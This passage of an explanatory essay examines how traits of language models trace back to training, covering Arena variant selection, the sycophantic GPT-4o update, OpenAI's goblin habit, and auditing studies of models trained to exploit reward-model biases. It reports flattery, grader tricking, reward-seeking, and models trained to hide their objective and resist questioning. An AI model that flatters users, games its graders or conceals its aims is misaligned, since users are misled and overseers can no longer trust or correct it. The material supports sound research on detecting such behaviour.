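where U is the probability that a randomly drawn candidate scores no higher than the one in question. With two variants, the covariance in the example is 0.28, so the winner averages 4.6 emojis. With 100 variants, it averages 6.5. Extra variants soon add little, but repeated rounds can add a lot. If each winner became the starting point for 27 new variants with the same spread, five rounds would raise the average to 14.

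We don't know whether anything like this happened at Meta. Singh and colleagues couldn't see the private variants' final scores, and Meta's description of a "chat optimized version" suggests at least some deliberate tuning. Meta also released a different version from the chatty one that did so well, so an investigator who studied only the released model might find no sign of the selection that produced the chatty one.

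Arena's data can also influence a model through imitation. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a fine-tuning mixture from zero to 70%, the resulting model's win rate on the ArenaHard test rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena's operators object that this test uses 500 fixed prompts and a language model as the judge, so the gain may not carry over to human voters.

### The operators' reply

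*The Leaderboard Illusion* mainly criticizes inflated scores. The highest of many scores is partly luck, so a developer that publishes only its highest score will look better than it should. To demonstrate this, Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of a small Cohere model, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different variants of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

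Arena's *Our response* points out that the error ranges of the identical copies overlap, as they should. It also criticises a simulation in which private testing raised the best score considerably, because the size of the gain depends on how much the simulated models vary, and the researchers set that variation arbitrarily. The simulation is also hard to interpret because the paper puts the gain at about 100 points for ten variants in one place and about 50 points for 20 in another.

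Arena itself estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, enough to win 51.6% of contests against an equally good model. It adds that this gain shrinks to zero as new votes arrive, that any developer may test privately, and that helping developers find their best models is good.

New votes would not remove the emojis, though the operators may well be right about the scores. In the example, new votes would correct any luck in the winner's score, but the winner would still use six emojis per answer. Luck does weaken selection. If half the variance in measured scores were luck, and the correlation of 0.5 were with the score that unlimited votes would give, the winner would average 5.4 emojis. If voters didn't care about emojis at all, the winner would average four, although about one winner in six would use six or more by chance.

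A developer who picks the variant that voters like best will get whatever traits accompany their approval, whether accuracy or emojis. Arena is right to call the result a real improvement if votes are the measure, but an investigator can't tell from the winning variant's style whether the developer rewarded that style in training.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 24 April and finished the next day. The updated model was noticeably more sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI says the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. Late on Sunday 27 April, the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives, to reduce the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

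OpenAI published two accounts of the cause. One, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (29 April), says the company had focused too much on short-term feedback while adjusting the model's personality. It mentions users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings only as a routine part of how OpenAI teaches its models.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025) is more specific. The update combined changes to how feedback was used, what ChatGPT retained about a user (its memory) and how fresh the data was, among other changes. It also added a reward based on the thumbs ratings. *GPT-4o sycophancy post mortem* quotes Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI employee, who believed this was the first time the company had added such a reward and thought that using thumbs-up data at all was risky.

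OpenAI states as fact that the update added the thumbs reward. It believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that users' ratings "likely" amplified the shift. It has seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but has no evidence of a broad effect. It calls all this an early assessment and does not report retraining the model without the thumbs reward. The disclosure therefore confirms that users' approval entered the training, but not how much of the flattery it caused.

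### Why the share of one change is hard to define

OpenAI says that each change had looked beneficial individually. Some arithmetic with invented figures shows how harmless changes could cause trouble together.

Suppose a flattering answer scores one point lower than a plain one under the main reward, the reference model flatters in 10% of answers, and β is 0.5. Fully optimised training then reduces flattery to 1.5%, by the exponential formula given earlier. Now suppose the thumbs reward gives flattering answers an extra 0.6 points, and some other change adds another 0.6. The model flatters in 4.8% of answers with either change alone, still below the reference model's 10%, and in 14.2% with both.

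If the thumbs reward came first, it would seem to add about three percentage points and the other change about nine. In the opposite order, the figures would swap. In such a case, no single figure describes how much of the flattery came from the thumbs reward. A developer can still find out how much less the finished model would flatter without that reward, but only by training the model again without it.

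Users' approval influenced the choice between finished models as well as the choice among answers during training. OpenAI gave the new model to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific pre-launch test for sycophancy and launched the model because of the positive signals from users.

### What an update and its reversal can show

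If outsiders had seen only the flattering version of GPT-4o, they would have had many possible explanations for the flattery. The model could have learned it from web text, from example answers written by an older chatbot, or from preference training in an earlier year. Comparing the flattering version with the previous one makes most of these explanations much less likely, because the two versions presumably shared most of that history. Old web text could explain why both versions flattered users to some extent, but not why one did it much more.

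The reversal is further evidence, because a change that appears with an update and disappears when the developer withdraws it probably came from the update. If users had instead begun to complain because a widely shared screenshot drew attention to an old habit, or because more of them had started asking for personal advice, restoring the old version should have made little difference.

This evidence would be stronger if OpenAI had published rates of flattery before, during and after the episode. Users knew about the rollback, so they may have stopped complaining partly because they expected the problem to be gone. OpenAI also changed the system prompt before the rollback and says this reduced much of the harm, so part of the improvement came from an instruction, without any change to the model's training.

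The larger weakness is that OpenAI introduced several changes together and withdrew them together. The reversal suggests that the update was the cause, but it can't separate the effect of the thumbs reward from the effects of the changes to memory or data. To separate three changes completely, OpenAI would need eight models, one for each combination of changes included or left out. OpenAI could run a smaller test by training one more model with everything in the update except the thumbs reward.

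The Llama episode has a similar weakness. Outsiders could compare two versions of one model, but they didn't know in how many ways the versions differed.

### Whether base models already agree with users

A model may come to please people without being selected by users' ratings. Perez and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*, tested models built by the AI company Anthropic. In a typical question, a user introduces herself as Alice, a language researcher, says she disagrees with the claim that most recent research in her field is on the wrong track, and asks whether the model agrees with the claim. A sycophantic model picks the answer that matches Alice's opinion.

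Larger models agreed with the user far more often than smaller ones. The amount of RLHF made little difference, and agreement was already high in models trained without it. Perez and colleagues suggest that base models learn this from web discussions, where people often talk to others who share their views. If they are right, an outsider who blamed raters for this agreement would be wrong about Anthropic's models.

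The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist found this result startling, because nothing in the prompt shows that the assistant shares Alice's views. *OpenAI API base models are not sycophantic at any size*, nostalgebraist's 2023 post, describes a test of OpenAI's models on the questions about language research. A model that ignored the user's opinion would give the matching answer a probability of about 50%. The base model davinci averaged 53.7%, and the newer davinci-002 53.5%. A commenter who worked at OpenAI reported 56.7% for the base version of GPT-4.

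Readers of the post proposed several explanations for the conflict:

- Perez and colleagues had counted how often the matching answer was the more probable one, while nostalgebraist had averaged its probability. nostalgebraist repeated the analysis with their measure and got very similar results.
- The original prompts ended with the words "I believe the best answer is", which the post had left out. Adding them changed the figures only slightly, and not in a consistent direction.
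- Anthropic's models without RLHF might have had some other training to act as an assistant. Ethan Perez said that they hadn't.

Nobody has explained the disagreement. The two companies trained their base models on different text, which might matter, but no one has tested this by training two base models that differ only in their text.

OpenAI's later models did agree with users. In an earlier and quicker run of the same test, nostalgebraist found agreement rates of 57% for the base model code-davinci-002, 95% for text-davinci-002 and 93% for text-davinci-003. Only text-davinci-003 had been through RLHF, so inferring RLHF from the high rate of agreement would have repeated janus's mistake about text-davinci-002.

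Like text-davinci-002, the older text-davinci-001 had learned by imitation, but it agreed only 60% of the time. The training method therefore doesn't explain the difference, and nostalgebraist guessed that OpenAI had used different human feedback data.

All these figures measure agreement with an opinion in a multiple-choice question. A model could ignore Alice's opinion and still call her question brilliant, so the results are weak evidence about whether base models flatter people the way GPT-4o did.

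### How preference training adds to it

Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for the cause of sycophancy in raters' choices. In existing preference data, raters were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's views. Both people and reward models sometimes preferred a convincingly written sycophantic answer to a correct one. Some kinds of sycophancy increased during reinforcement learning, but the model the researchers studied was already sycophantic when that stage began. It had been through supervised fine-tuning, so its sycophancy at that point can't resolve the dispute about base models.

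*Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) draws a much stronger conclusion from the finding about raters. It argues that no amount of preference data can remove sycophancy, because agreement with the user is easy to mistake for quality in any comparison of two answers. Evidence described earlier counts against this claim and suggests that preference training can push in either direction. The reward models that Shapira and colleagues tested favoured correcting the user on most prompts, and Tülu 3 8B gave way to users slightly less often after DPO.

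Shapira and colleagues point out that most earlier evidence that RLHF amplifies sycophancy is observational, and often doesn't show whether the increase came from the learned reward, the training algorithm or both. In their analysis, training that maximises a reward can only amplify a bias towards agreement that the reward already contains. When the reward is learned from comparisons, they trace this bias to the raters and derive a measure of it that predicts when the reward will favour agreement over correctness.

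Blank and colleagues' experiments with Olmo 3 complicate this account, because agreement rose most with the delta-learning pairs, which nobody had judged. A reward can therefore favour agreement without any rater bias.

Shapira and colleagues also propose deducting points from answers that agree with a false belief. They derive the smallest deduction that keeps sycophancy from rising above the reference model's level while changing the result of ordinary training as little as possible. Suppose the reference model agrees with a mistaken user 20% of the time, agreeing answers score half a point higher than corrections, and β is 0.5. Ordinary training would raise agreement to 40%, but deducting half a point from every agreeing answer would keep it at 20%.

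The same correction could help an investigator who can retrain a model. In the example, the 20% that remains after the deduction comes from earlier stages, and the other 20 percentage points come from the reward. Nobody outside OpenAI can make this comparison for GPT-4o, because it requires both the reward and the model from before reinforcement learning.

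## Goblins in OpenAI's GPT-5 models

OpenAI's models had begun to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors, and a year after the GPT-4o update, OpenAI traced this habit to one reward. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), published on 29 April, describes how the company found the cause in its own training records, which the outsiders who studied "delve" did not have.

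In November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI looked into the model's verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had come across the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked colleagues to include them in the investigation. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% after the launch and use of "gremlin" by 52%, but nobody was very alarmed by the increases.

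The increase was larger with GPT-5.4. In *Why is GPT-5.4 obsessed with Goblins?*, a thread on the forum Hacker News, the user pants2 reported finding one of the two words in over half of conversations, in phrases such as "hiding exclusions like little goblins". OpenAI investigated again and, in mid-March 2026, retired the ChatGPT setting that produced most of the mentions of goblins.

GPT-5.5 had the habit too. OpenAI employees noticed it while testing the model in Codex, the company's coding tool, and added an instruction to suppress it. The instruction, which Willison (2026) quoted on 28 April, forbids any talk of "goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons, or other animals or creatures" unless clearly relevant. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* quotes the academic Ethan Mollick, who inferred that without the instruction the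 model would mention goblins a lot. OpenAI published its explanation on 29 April.

### Most goblins came from one setting

ChatGPT let users choose a personality, which added a system prompt. The prompt for the "Nerdy" personality began by describing "an unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise AI mentor to a human". Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin". It produced about 78 times as many mentions per response as the other settings (66.7/2.5 against 33.3/97.5).

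OpenAI argues that a broad internet trend would have spread more evenly. The concentration rules out any cause that acts equally on all answers. But a model could have learned from web text that playful people joke about goblins, and then mentioned them mostly when told to be playful. People who choose a nerdy chatbot may also ask more questions about fantasy games. So the prompt and its users could have produced the concentration without any reward for mentioning goblins.

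Changes between models make that less likely. PC Gamer's *'Where the goblins came from'* gives figures from an OpenAI chart comparing GPT-5.4 with GPT-5.2.

| Personality | Change in mentions of "goblin" |
|---|---|
| Nerdy | +3,881% |
| Quirky | +737% |
| Friendly | +265% |
| Default | +64% |
| Efficient, Professional | decrease |

If the Nerdy prompt and its users stayed much the same, they can't explain a 40-fold rise. If most other responses came from the default setting, GPT-5.2 used "goblin" roughly three times as often under Nerdy as elsewhere (78 × 1.64/39.8). Most of the word's concentration in Nerdy responses would then have appeared between the two models, which suggests a cause in training.

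### Comparing answers to the same task

OpenAI next looked at answers that its models had produced during reinforcement learning. With help from Codex, it compared those containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that contained neither. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it tended to score answers with either word higher in 76.2% of the datasets examined.

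Comparing answers to the same task rules out differences between tasks as the explanation for the link between goblins and high scores. A request for a fantasy story invites both goblins and playful writing, so across many different tasks, answers that mention goblins would tend to score higher even if the word itself had no effect on the reward.

Chance is also an unlikely explanation. OpenAI doesn't give the number of datasets, but 21 is the smallest number that could produce 76.2% (16 of 21). If the datasets were independent, a reward unrelated to goblins would reach at least that percentage only about 1.3% of the time. Checking several rewards makes a chance result more likely, but the one that stood out was for the personality already under suspicion.

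The comparison can't show that the creature words themselves raised the score. Answers that mention goblins may be livelier throughout, so the reward could have favoured playfulness, as OpenAI intended, and goblins could have increased as a correlated response. Counterfactual pairs would help separate these explanations. For example, OpenAI could replace "a little goblin in the code" with "a little glitch in the code", leave the rest of the answer unchanged, and score both versions. OpenAI describes no such test, though it says it unknowingly gave particularly high rewards to metaphors with creatures.

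The share of datasets also doesn't show how much higher the creature answers scored. By the exponential formula given earlier, a 40-fold rise in the odds of a goblin requires a reward advantage of 0.37 points if β is 0.1, or 3.7 points if β is 1. OpenAI published neither the advantage nor β, so outsiders can't check whether the reward was strong enough to cause such a rise.

### How the habit spread to other settings

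The Nerdy reward applied only to answers written under the Nerdy prompt. To see whether the habit was spreading beyond those answers, OpenAI tracked mentions of goblins and gremlins during training, both with and without the prompt. Mentions rose by nearly the same proportion either way, so the increase did not depend on the prompt. Another reward could in principle have raised both rates, but only the Nerdy one had stood out in the audit.

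Equal relative increases would make sense if training strengthened a general tendency to use the words and the prompt multiplied that tendency. For illustration, take a hypothetical case in which 0.5% of answers under the Nerdy prompt mentioned a goblin before training and 5% did afterwards. If the rate elsewhere was always 78 times lower, it would have risen tenfold too, from 0.006% to 0.06%, but few users would notice.

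The figures in PC Gamer's table are hard to reconcile with this. In use, mentions rose about 40-fold under Nerdy and by less than two-thirds under the default personality. The two comparisons differ, since one follows samples during training and the other compares two released models, but OpenAI does not explain the discrepancy. Users saw a large rise in mentions under the more playful settings and a fall under the most businesslike ones.

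In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied when such a habit spreads to other system prompts. They fine-tuned small Qwen and Llama chat models on answers that all mentioned a goblin, using one system prompt in each training run, and then counted goblins under that prompt and others. When the training prompt was the opening sentence of OpenAI's Nerdy prompt, the habit mostly stayed with it, and the goblin rate was 62 percentage points higher under that prompt than under others. When the training prompt was "You are a helpful assistant", the habit spread, and the Qwen model mentioned goblins in 56% of answers under the training prompt and 39% under other prompts.

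A model's earlier training also mattered. The next table gives the share of answers that mentioned a goblin, averaged over three specific training prompts.

| Goblin training | Under the specific prompt | Under other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| With the specific prompt only | 63.8% | 0.4% |
| With no system prompt only | 40.2% | 46.4% |
| With no system prompt, then with the specific prompt | 72.8% | 68.0% |

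In the last row, the second round of training used only the specific prompt but still raised the rate under other prompts from 46% to 68%. A reward given only under the Nerdy prompt might similarly have strengthened a habit that OpenAI's models already had under other prompts. That habit was presumably far weaker than the one in this experiment.

These models learned by imitation, whereas OpenAI applied its reward through reinforcement learning. Zhao and colleagues, however, used reinforcement learning to train a Qwen model on programming tasks with a grader that the model could trick. Before training, the model never tricked the grader. After training under a prompt about being an expert programmer, it did so in 50% of answers under that prompt, 42% with no system prompt, and 54% under a prompt that forbade tricking the grader. A habit rewarded under one prompt can therefore spread even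 to a prompt that prohibits it.

### From one model to the next

GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality, but it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did with Nerdy excluded from the comparison. The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s ‘goblin’ problem* quotes a user who said the model kept calling bugs "gremlins" and "goblins" after they connected it to OpenClaw, a tool for running automated agents.

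OpenAI searched GPT-5.5's SFT data and found many examples containing the two words. GPT-5.5 could have learned the habit by imitating these examples, without being rewarded for it at that stage. OpenAI also identified "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" as similar tics, but found that most uses of "frog" were appropriate.

OpenAI describes a feedback loop in which rewarding a playful style also rewards some answers that happen to mention goblins, so the model mentions goblins more often. Some of its answers are then used as examples in supervised fine-tuning, which strengthens the habit. They can also enter preference data.

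Suppose the reward triples the chance that one model mentions a goblin, from 1 in 1,000 to 3 in 1,000. A second model that learns to imitate the first perfectly starts at 3 in 1,000. Its rate stays there if the developer has removed the reward, but triples again, to 9 in 1,000, if the reward is still in use. Training the second model on only the first model's most playful answers would add another round of selection, much as choosing the answers labellers rated highest did for text-davinci-002.

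An investigator with GPT-5.5's checkpoints might therefore see mentions of goblins increase during SFT and conclude that no reward was involved. Even if that is true of GPT-5.5, reward may have produced the habit in the model that wrote its SFT examples. To trace the habit to its source, the investigator would need to know where those examples came from.

OpenAI gives less evidence for this part of its account than for the rest. The company doesn't say how many examples contained creature words, how many of those examples earlier models had written, or whether the words were more common than in human text. GPT-5.5 began training before OpenAI had found the cause, so the Nerdy reward may also have affected that model directly.

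### What the fall and the fixes can show

Goblin mentions dropped in GPT-5.4 when OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality, but the drop is weak evidence about the reward. Retiring the personality removed its prompt but left the model's earlier training in place. If Nerdy users had moved to the other settings and got goblins at the usual rate there, total mentions would have fallen by about 66%, even if the prompt alone had caused the concentration of mentions in Nerdy and no reward had ever favoured goblins.

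Training the model again without the reward would be a much better test, but OpenAI has not reported doing this. It has removed the reward from training and also filtered out data containing creature words. If later models mention fewer goblins, either change could be the cause, and the GPT-4o rollback left the same uncertainty.

The published figures also leave out absolute rates. A rise of 175% could take the word from 1 in 100,000 answers to 2.75 in 100,000, or from 1 in 100 to 2.75 in 100. Users' reports don't establish the rate, because people who notice goblins are more likely to write about them. The habit does have some independent confirmation. *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later*, a post written just before OpenAI's disclosure, reports that Arena said the phenomenon was real and published a chart of creature words in its own traffic, where no instruction suppressed them.

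### Goblins before GPT-5.1

OpenAI acknowledges that the habit may have started before GPT-5.1, and at least one user has dated evidence that it did. Ace Linguist's *The Gremlins and Goblins in ChatGPT* (2026) reports a search of the blogger's own chats. "Gremlin" first appeared on 23 November 2024, in an answer from GPT-4o, and became frequent in March and April 2025. "Goblin" first appeared on 27 March 2025, but that conversation would no longer load, so it is uncertain which model wrote it.

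Ace Linguist suspects that the words came from the social network Tumblr, where people call themselves "gremlins" and "art goblins". OpenAI reportedly made deals in 2024 to train on data from Tumblr and Reddit, but the blogger could not establish whether it used any of that data to train these models. The creature words seemed to appear in response to casual writing, and never in Codex, which the blogger always addressed in an authoritative tone.

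One person's chats can't show how common the words were. But occasional early mentions of goblins fit OpenAI's account, because a reward can only amplify something the model already writes now and then. A large increase before the Nerdy reward existed would need another cause, and OpenAI doesn't say when it first used that reward. The model could have first learned to mention goblins from web text, and the reward could have made it do so more often later.

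### What outsiders guessed

*Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* collected several explanations proposed before the disclosure. The blogger Scott Alexander thought that a couple of raters must have been very fond of goblin imagery and that some quirk of training had exaggerated their approval. Another writer suspected reinforcement learning on programming problems, since engineers like to call code behaviour "cursed". A Hacker News user suggested a watermark. None of these guesses involved a personality setting.

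*Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* also reports tests in which each model answered each question ten times. Asked for a creature beginning with G, GPT-5.5 answered "giraffe" every time. Asked for a favourite word beginning with "g" and ending with "n", GPT-5.2 chose "goblin" eight times, GPT-5.4 three times and GPT-5.5 never. *Goblin Mode* concludes that the goblins were probably not a product of RLHF, because a habit learned through RLHF should have shown up in ordinary chat.

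That expectation was wrong. Training had rewarded playful answers under one prompt, and the resulting habit was in how the model made metaphors, so direct questions about creatures and favourite words were a poor way to find it. A brief test in the wrong setting can miss a feature that training strongly favoured.

The author later added that Alexander seemed to have been right. He was right that training had exaggerated a reward for a certain style, but in its account OpenAI mentions no raters who loved goblins and doesn't say who or what judged nerdiness. The scores could have come from a reward model trained on people's choices, or from a language model given a description of the personality to grade against. Either could have given goblins high scores as a sign of playfulness, even if nobody at OpenAI and none of its raters liked them.

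## Experiments in which the trained-in objective is known

Outsiders can't check OpenAI's account of the goblins, because it rests on records that only OpenAI holds. Some researchers avoid this problem by choosing an objective themselves, training a model to pursue it, and then testing whether other people or an algorithm can identify it.

### Fifty-two invented biases

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, March 2025) describes an experiment of this kind on Anthropic's chatbot Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers invented 52 errors that reward models might make, such as scoring recipes higher if they contain chocolate, preferring an unusual way of naming variables in Python code, and penalising answers that recommend seeing a doctor.

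The researchers first trained the model to predict synthetic documents that stated as fact that reward models have these biases. The documents imitated ordinary training text, such as paper abstracts, company memos and chat logs, and some cited an invented Oxford study. In one document, a food blogger reports that AI reward models give higher scores to recipes with chocolate, even where it doesn't belong.

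They then trained the model to exploit 47 of the biases, first with supervised fine-tuning on example answers and then with reinforcement learning. The reward simulated a reward model that actually had those 47 biases. They held out the other five by using no example answers in which one of them could have applied and by ignoring them in the reward.

Another language model checked whether each bias was relevant to an answer (did it contain a recipe?) and whether the answer exploited it (did the recipe include chocolate?). After learning from the documents alone, the trained model exploited both groups of biases about as often as the original Haiku did. During the later training, it came to exploit the 47 trained biases much more often, as expected, and the five held-out ones much more often too.

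### Features that training never rewarded

One of the held-out biases was a preference for poems that end with a stanza about the poem itself. An outsider who noticed unusually many of these stanzas would probably conclude, wrongly, that training had rewarded them.

This differs from the correlated responses described earlier, in which a feature becomes more common because it appears in the same answers as a rewarded one. Chocolate in recipes and stanzas in poems appear in different answers. But real training adjusts weights that serve every prompt, so its effects can spread, as the mentions of goblins did beyond the Nerdy setting. The exponential formula can't explain the stanzas because it treats each prompt separately. If the reward scores poems with and without the stanza equally, the formula predicts no change in how often the model writes it.

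Marks and colleagues conclude that the model had learned a general objective of doing whatever it believed reward models rate highly. They count a model as having an objective if it acts consistently with pursuing that objective in many settings, including settings that were not part of its training.

A model might instead have learned to show every habit on the Oxford study's list without linking them to reward. To test this, the researchers gave the model several news articles, one of which reported a bias that was not among the 52, such as a preference for code blocks. They then asked about a different article. In one example, the model answered a question about a solar panel in an unnecessary code block.

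The control for suggestibility was a set of articles about the preferences of four other parties, such as mathematicians and academic reviewers. Neither the original Haiku nor the model that had only learned from the documents followed reward models' supposed preferences more than those of the other parties. The difference between reward models and the other parties grew throughout the later training.

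When the researchers left out the documents and kept the rest of the training, the model showed these behaviours much less often. The effect therefore depended largely on what the model had read about reward models. Two other ways of dividing the biases into 47 and five gave similar results.

The experiment made such generalisation unusually easy, because the documents stated each bias outright and training then rewarded 47 of them together. It shows that a model can acquire features in this way, but not how often this happens by accident. Accidental cases are plausible, because ordinary web text also discusses reward models' tendency to favour length and flattery.

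### The blind audit

Marks and colleagues then had four teams investigate the model without knowing how it was trained. The teams had to explain why it ended poems with stanzas about the poem itself, and list other behaviours with the same cause. A correct report had to attribute the stanzas to reward-model biases and identify more than 90% of the 52 biases.

Asking the model about its objective was unlikely to reveal it. One of the 47 trained biases was that reward models give extremely low scores to answers admitting that flaws in RLHF might affect a model's behaviour. The reinforcement learning also included attempts to extract the objective, to train the model to resist them.

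| | Team 1 | Team 2 | Team 3 | Team 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | yes | yes | yes, but unused | no |
| Training data | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Sparse autoencoders | allowed | allowed | forbidden | unavailable |
| Hours to the key discovery | 1.5 | 11 | 6 | none after 14+ |
| Total researcher-hours | 1.5 | 31 | 10 | 70+ |
| Found the cause | yes | yes | yes | no |

A sparse autoencoder splits a model's internal activity into many separate signals, which researchers label by looking at the text that activates them most. Team 1 gave the model a sentence describing an AI with potentially concerning behaviours and looked at which signals it activated. One of them also activated strongly on the synthetic documents about reward-model biases, which made up only 0.01% of the 4.5 million text sequences the team had received.

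Team 2 first chatted with the model and listed its oddities, such as film recommendations at the end of unrelated answers. The team then traced the signals active at these moments and eventually found the same documents.

Team 3 wrote the beginning of the model's answers, phrased as the model's private notes on what not to mention. Over hundreds of samples, the continuations repeatedly mentioned reward models and an Oxford study about RLHF. The team planned to search the training data for these terms, but moments before doing so it found a synthetic document by searching for a fictional person's name, which happened to recur through an accident of the set-up.

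Team 4 had only ordinary access to the model through an interface. It identified fewer than 15% of the behaviours and never found their cause, though it noticed that the model rated its own sycophancy at 8.5 out of 10. According to Marks and colleagues, the team could not rule out that developers had directly trained the model to show its quirks. That explanation was correct for 47 of the biases but wrong for the stanzas. The model's answers did not distinguish the two cases, but the training data would have, because it contained no examples of the stanzas.

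Anthropic's summary, *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), describes access to training data as crucial. The comparison between teams 3 and 4 supports this, since team 3 in practice studied the model only through its answers. But each condition had only one team, and team 4's members came from outside Anthropic. The training data also contained documents that practically stated the solution, which real training data seldom does. Anthropic advises against drawing strong conclusions from the teams' relative performance.

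Researchers who knew the trained-in objective later tested how much the autoencoders had helped. Searching the training data for text similar in meaning to team 1's sentence found the documents just as well as the autoencoder did, but the autoencoder did better on other questions. A search based on an omelette recipe containing chocolate found only recipes, while the signals active as the model wrote such a recipe included some for reward-model biases. Switching these signals on and off showed that they caused the chocolate to appear. This test gives stronger evidence about the source of a feature than any count of how often the feature appears, but it requires the model's weights.

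### An open replication

In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (December 2025), Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues repeated the training on Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, whose weights are public. They used the same synthetic documents but replaced the later SFT and reinforcement learning with DPO. For each prompt, they sampled several answers, counted the biases each one exploited, and paired the two that exploited the most with the two that exploited the fewest.

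They again held out five biases and removed any data these applied to. DPO made the model exploit both the trained and the held-out biases more, so the main result does not depend on Claude or on reinforcement learning. DPO, which learns from comparisons, generalised better to the held-out biases than SFT, which only imitated the high-scoring answers.

The replication also gives a reason to distrust a model's account of its own training. Before Sheshadri and colleagues trained the model to conceal its objective, a user asked it why it had given a probability as both a percentage and odds. Its answer attributed this to biased reward models used in RLHF and referred to the Oxford study. The model was repeating an explanation from its training text, but that study was fictional, and the researchers had used DPO to bring out such habits.

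After the concealment training, the model almost never revealed its objective. Two indirect ways of questioning it also failed. The first had the model write the user's side of the conversation, and the second asked it to complete a description of an assistant with strange habits. In Marks and colleagues' experiment, the first had produced information about reward-model biases in 1.2% of samples and the second in 11.4%.

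An existing sparse autoencoder for Llama was more promising. One of its signals was active both on the synthetic documents and where the model exploited several different biases. The same signal responded to chemistry and other technical text in the original model, so an auditor might not have recognised its importance. Sheshadri and colleagues did not run an auditing game and say they are unsure whether the signal would have helped an auditing team.

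### A rewarded habit or an aim at reward

Researchers can easily name a planted objective because they chose it. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to tell a rewarded habit from a general tendency to seek reward in an ordinary model. It is a collaboration between OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation.

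Their example of a habit is a coding model that always adds an instruction to skip difficult tests. It may do so because this once earned points, without reasoning about rewards. They define a reward-seeker as a model that changes its behaviour according to what it believes its grader rewards. Such a model may behave well if it believes good behaviour earns the reward.

To tell the two apart, the researchers fine-tune two copies of a model on opposite sets of synthetic documents. Python programmers can write many repeated operations either as a loop or as a more compact "list comprehension". One copy learns that graders reward comprehensions while another authority, such as the user or OpenAI's leadership, prefers loops. The other copy learns the reverse. The measure is

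grader gap = share of comprehensions in the copy whose grader prefers them − share in the copy whose grader prefers loops.

If the copies used comprehensions 90% and 20% of the time, the gap would be 70 percentage points. A model with a fixed habit of using comprehensions would use them equally often in both copies, so its gap would be zero. A model that followed the other authority would have a negative gap.

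If the documents described only a grader's preference for comprehensions, the model might use comprehensions more often simply because they had become more familiar, or because it inferred that users want them too. Neither effect would lead the model to favour the grader when the documents also give the user the opposite preference.

Højmark and colleagues applied the test to checkpoints from one reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 model, taken before any safety training. The grader gap tended to grow from early to late checkpoints, while the gaps between other authorities stayed near zero. In another test, the model had to break a promise to complete a coding task. The late checkpoint's honesty depended much more than the early one's on whether it had learned that graders reward honesty or that they reward success.

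They also checked the method on models whose training was known. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained the open model gpt-oss-120b to exploit flaws in grading. The trained model's gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. The researchers then trained three more versions to please the user, the grader or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the test correctly identified which authority each version favoured. These results support the measure well, but the unmodified model's 33-point gap means that a positive gap alone isn't evidence of training to exploit graders.

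Reward-seeking weakens the link between features of a model's outputs and its past training. A reward-seeker may write long answers only because it has learned, perhaps from a paper, that graders like length, and it may stop when it learns otherwise. An outsider would find that the answers are unusually long and that raters liked length, but training may never have rewarded it. The test can reveal reward-seeking, but running it requires the ability to fine-tune the model.

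### Recovering a reward from two models' answers

Inverse reinforcement learning is a method for inferring a reward from behaviour. Researchers on language models more often use it to learn a reward from human data, and Sun and van der Schaar (2025) emphasise this use in their review, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*. A few groups instead apply it to models that have already been through RLHF. *Insights from the Inverse* (2024) reports recovering approximations to a reward for avoiding toxic text. It also warns that different rewards could explain the same behaviour and that results depend on model size.

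*IR³* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) needs only samples, whereas the inversion formula described earlier needs the probability of each answer under two models. It trains a network to score answers so that the network can pick out the trained model's answer when it is shown alongside four from the baseline.

The earlier example with long answers shows why this works. The trained model writes long answers 65% of the time and the reference model 20%. Suppose we have one answer from each model, and one is long and the other short. The odds that the long one came from the trained model are (0.65 × 0.8)/(0.35 × 0.2), or about 7.4. The natural logarithm of 7.4 is 2.0, so the network should learn to score long answers two points higher. Two points is the true one-point advantage divided by β, which was 0.5.

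Beigi and colleagues tested the method by training Llama 2 7B with five known reward models. The recovered rewards ranked answers much as the originals did, with correlations between 0.81 and 0.89. (The paper's introduction gives 0.89 as the minimum, which its table contradicts.) The recovered and original rewards also agreed on which of two answers was better in about 84 to 88% of cases. When the researchers trained new models on the recovered rewards, GPT-4 preferred their answers to those of the original RLHF models in 46 to 49% of comparisons, close to the 50% expected of identical models.

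These results are impressive, but RLHF was the only difference between the models in each pair, and the researchers had the exact baseline. Like the formula, the method is weak when the baseline is wrong or the developer used only SFT.

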